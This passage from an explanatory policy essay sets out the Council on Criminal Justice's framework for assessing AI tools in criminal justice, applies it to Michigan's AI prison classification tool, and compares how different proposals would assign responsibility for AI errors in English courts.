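The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) gives agencies a voluntary procedure rather than a list of permitted tools. The council is an American think tank whose funders include Microsoft. The task force that wrote the framework includes police leaders, civil rights advocates, AI developers and people who have been in prison.

An agency first defines the problem it wants to solve and checks that it is ready to use AI. It then screens the system for prohibited uses, such as making decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, or impairing a person's right to contest or appeal a decision. The agency must remove any prohibited use or abandon the system. England's automatic convictions might fail the test on appeals, since Owen loses his ordinary right to challenge the sentence in the Crown Court.

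The agency then rates the system's risk and its likely benefit. Risk is "substantial" if the system influences detention, bail, charging, a plea, sentencing or parole, so a tool for intermediate decisions is treated as strictly as one for the final sentence. The task force deliberately set a low threshold, under which a risk of four or more out of ten could count as substantial. If the risk is substantial and the benefit low, the agency should generally avoid the system. If both are substantial, it may use the system with extra safeguards and the written approval of the agency's head.

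Under the framework, benefits must be measured against the best alternative use of the same money rather than against doing nothing. The Dutch probation service, for example, would have had to compare OxRec with spending the money on more staff time. The framework also gives less weight to an agency's savings when the people it deals with bear the risk of errors.

The task force has since worked through three hypothetical uses of AI in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026). These are software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, general AI tools for public defenders, and tools that assign prisoners to security levels. From 1 December 2026, Michigan will use an AI tool of the last kind to help place prisoners in one of four levels, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence*. The lowest level allows the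 most movement and prepares people for release, while the highest keeps them under close supervision.

Under the framework's questions, this would be a substantial-risk system, because it affects prisoners' access to programmes and could restrict them wrongly. The benefit is less certain. Michigan's prison department expects predictions of violence to improve by 30%, but the framework recommends scepticism about promised gains without independent evidence. A pilot is the right way to get that evidence, if the department sets its criteria for success beforehand. The department will also need to interpret the results carefully, because a prisoner placed under close supervision on the basis of a prediction has fewer chances to attack anyone. If he attacks no one, the restrictions may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

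The framework defines meaningful oversight more fully than Virginia's statute. Under its definition, reviewers need the relevant information, enough time, training, the authority to override, a record of what they did and accountability for it. But the framework asks staff to document every override and their reasons for it, and doesn't as clearly require them to explain agreement. An official with 40 files to review can therefore save time by agreeing with the software. Requiring a one-sentence explanation in either case would remove that incentive.

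### Who answers for an error

These proposals say more about preventing errors than about who answers for them. The table shows where responsibility would most plausibly fall.

| Proposal | A mistake in one case | A fault that affects many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Buckland, Tiers 0 and 1 | The judge | A joint board of judges, lawyers and technologists should find it, but who pays is unclear |
| Buckland, Tiers 2 and 3 | A judge corrects it on appeal, though none made the original decision | As above |
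| Leveson | The human who took the decision | The court or prosecution service that adopted the tool |
| Delegation of whole tasks | The court service | The court service, which may claim against the supplier |
| Council on Criminal Justice | The official who used the tool | Named officials at the agency, which may claim against the supplier |

Holding the judge responsible for everything would be simple but unfair. Under the EU's AI Act, courts that have to assign someone to oversee a high-risk system may well choose the judges who use it. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines that arrangement, in which a judge reviews each output and decides whether to follow, override or disregard it. It is fair to hold a judge responsible for ignoring an obvious mistake in Leah's file, but not for failing to notice that a program had swapped two formulas, as OxRec did, because each score would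 have looked plausible by itself.

English judges are also immune from being sued for their decisions, so "the judge is responsible" mainly means that a higher court can correct her decision. If a faulty summary added six weeks to Leah's time in prison, she might win her appeal only after her release. She would be unlikely to receive compensation, because the state's scheme covers people whose convictions are overturned and who can show that they were innocent, not people who were guilty but served too long.

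Suppliers can be held responsible for faults only if the contract provides for it. The task force wants contracts to include enforceable performance standards and rights to audit the system and end the agreement. These terms protect the agency that bought the software. Leah is not a party to the contract, so she would need a separate legal right to compensation from the court service, which could then recover the money from the supplier.

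The ministry is the natural body to answer to the public, since a minister can be questioned in Parliament. But in England the court service is an agency of the Ministry of Justice, and a government that controls the software deciding criminal cases also has some control over the results. Buckland's joint board would reduce the risk of government influence by giving judges and lawyers a say. It should not be the only body that investigates faults, because its members would be examining a system they had approved. An outside inspectorate, like the one that found the errors in OxRec, would have less reason to defend the system.
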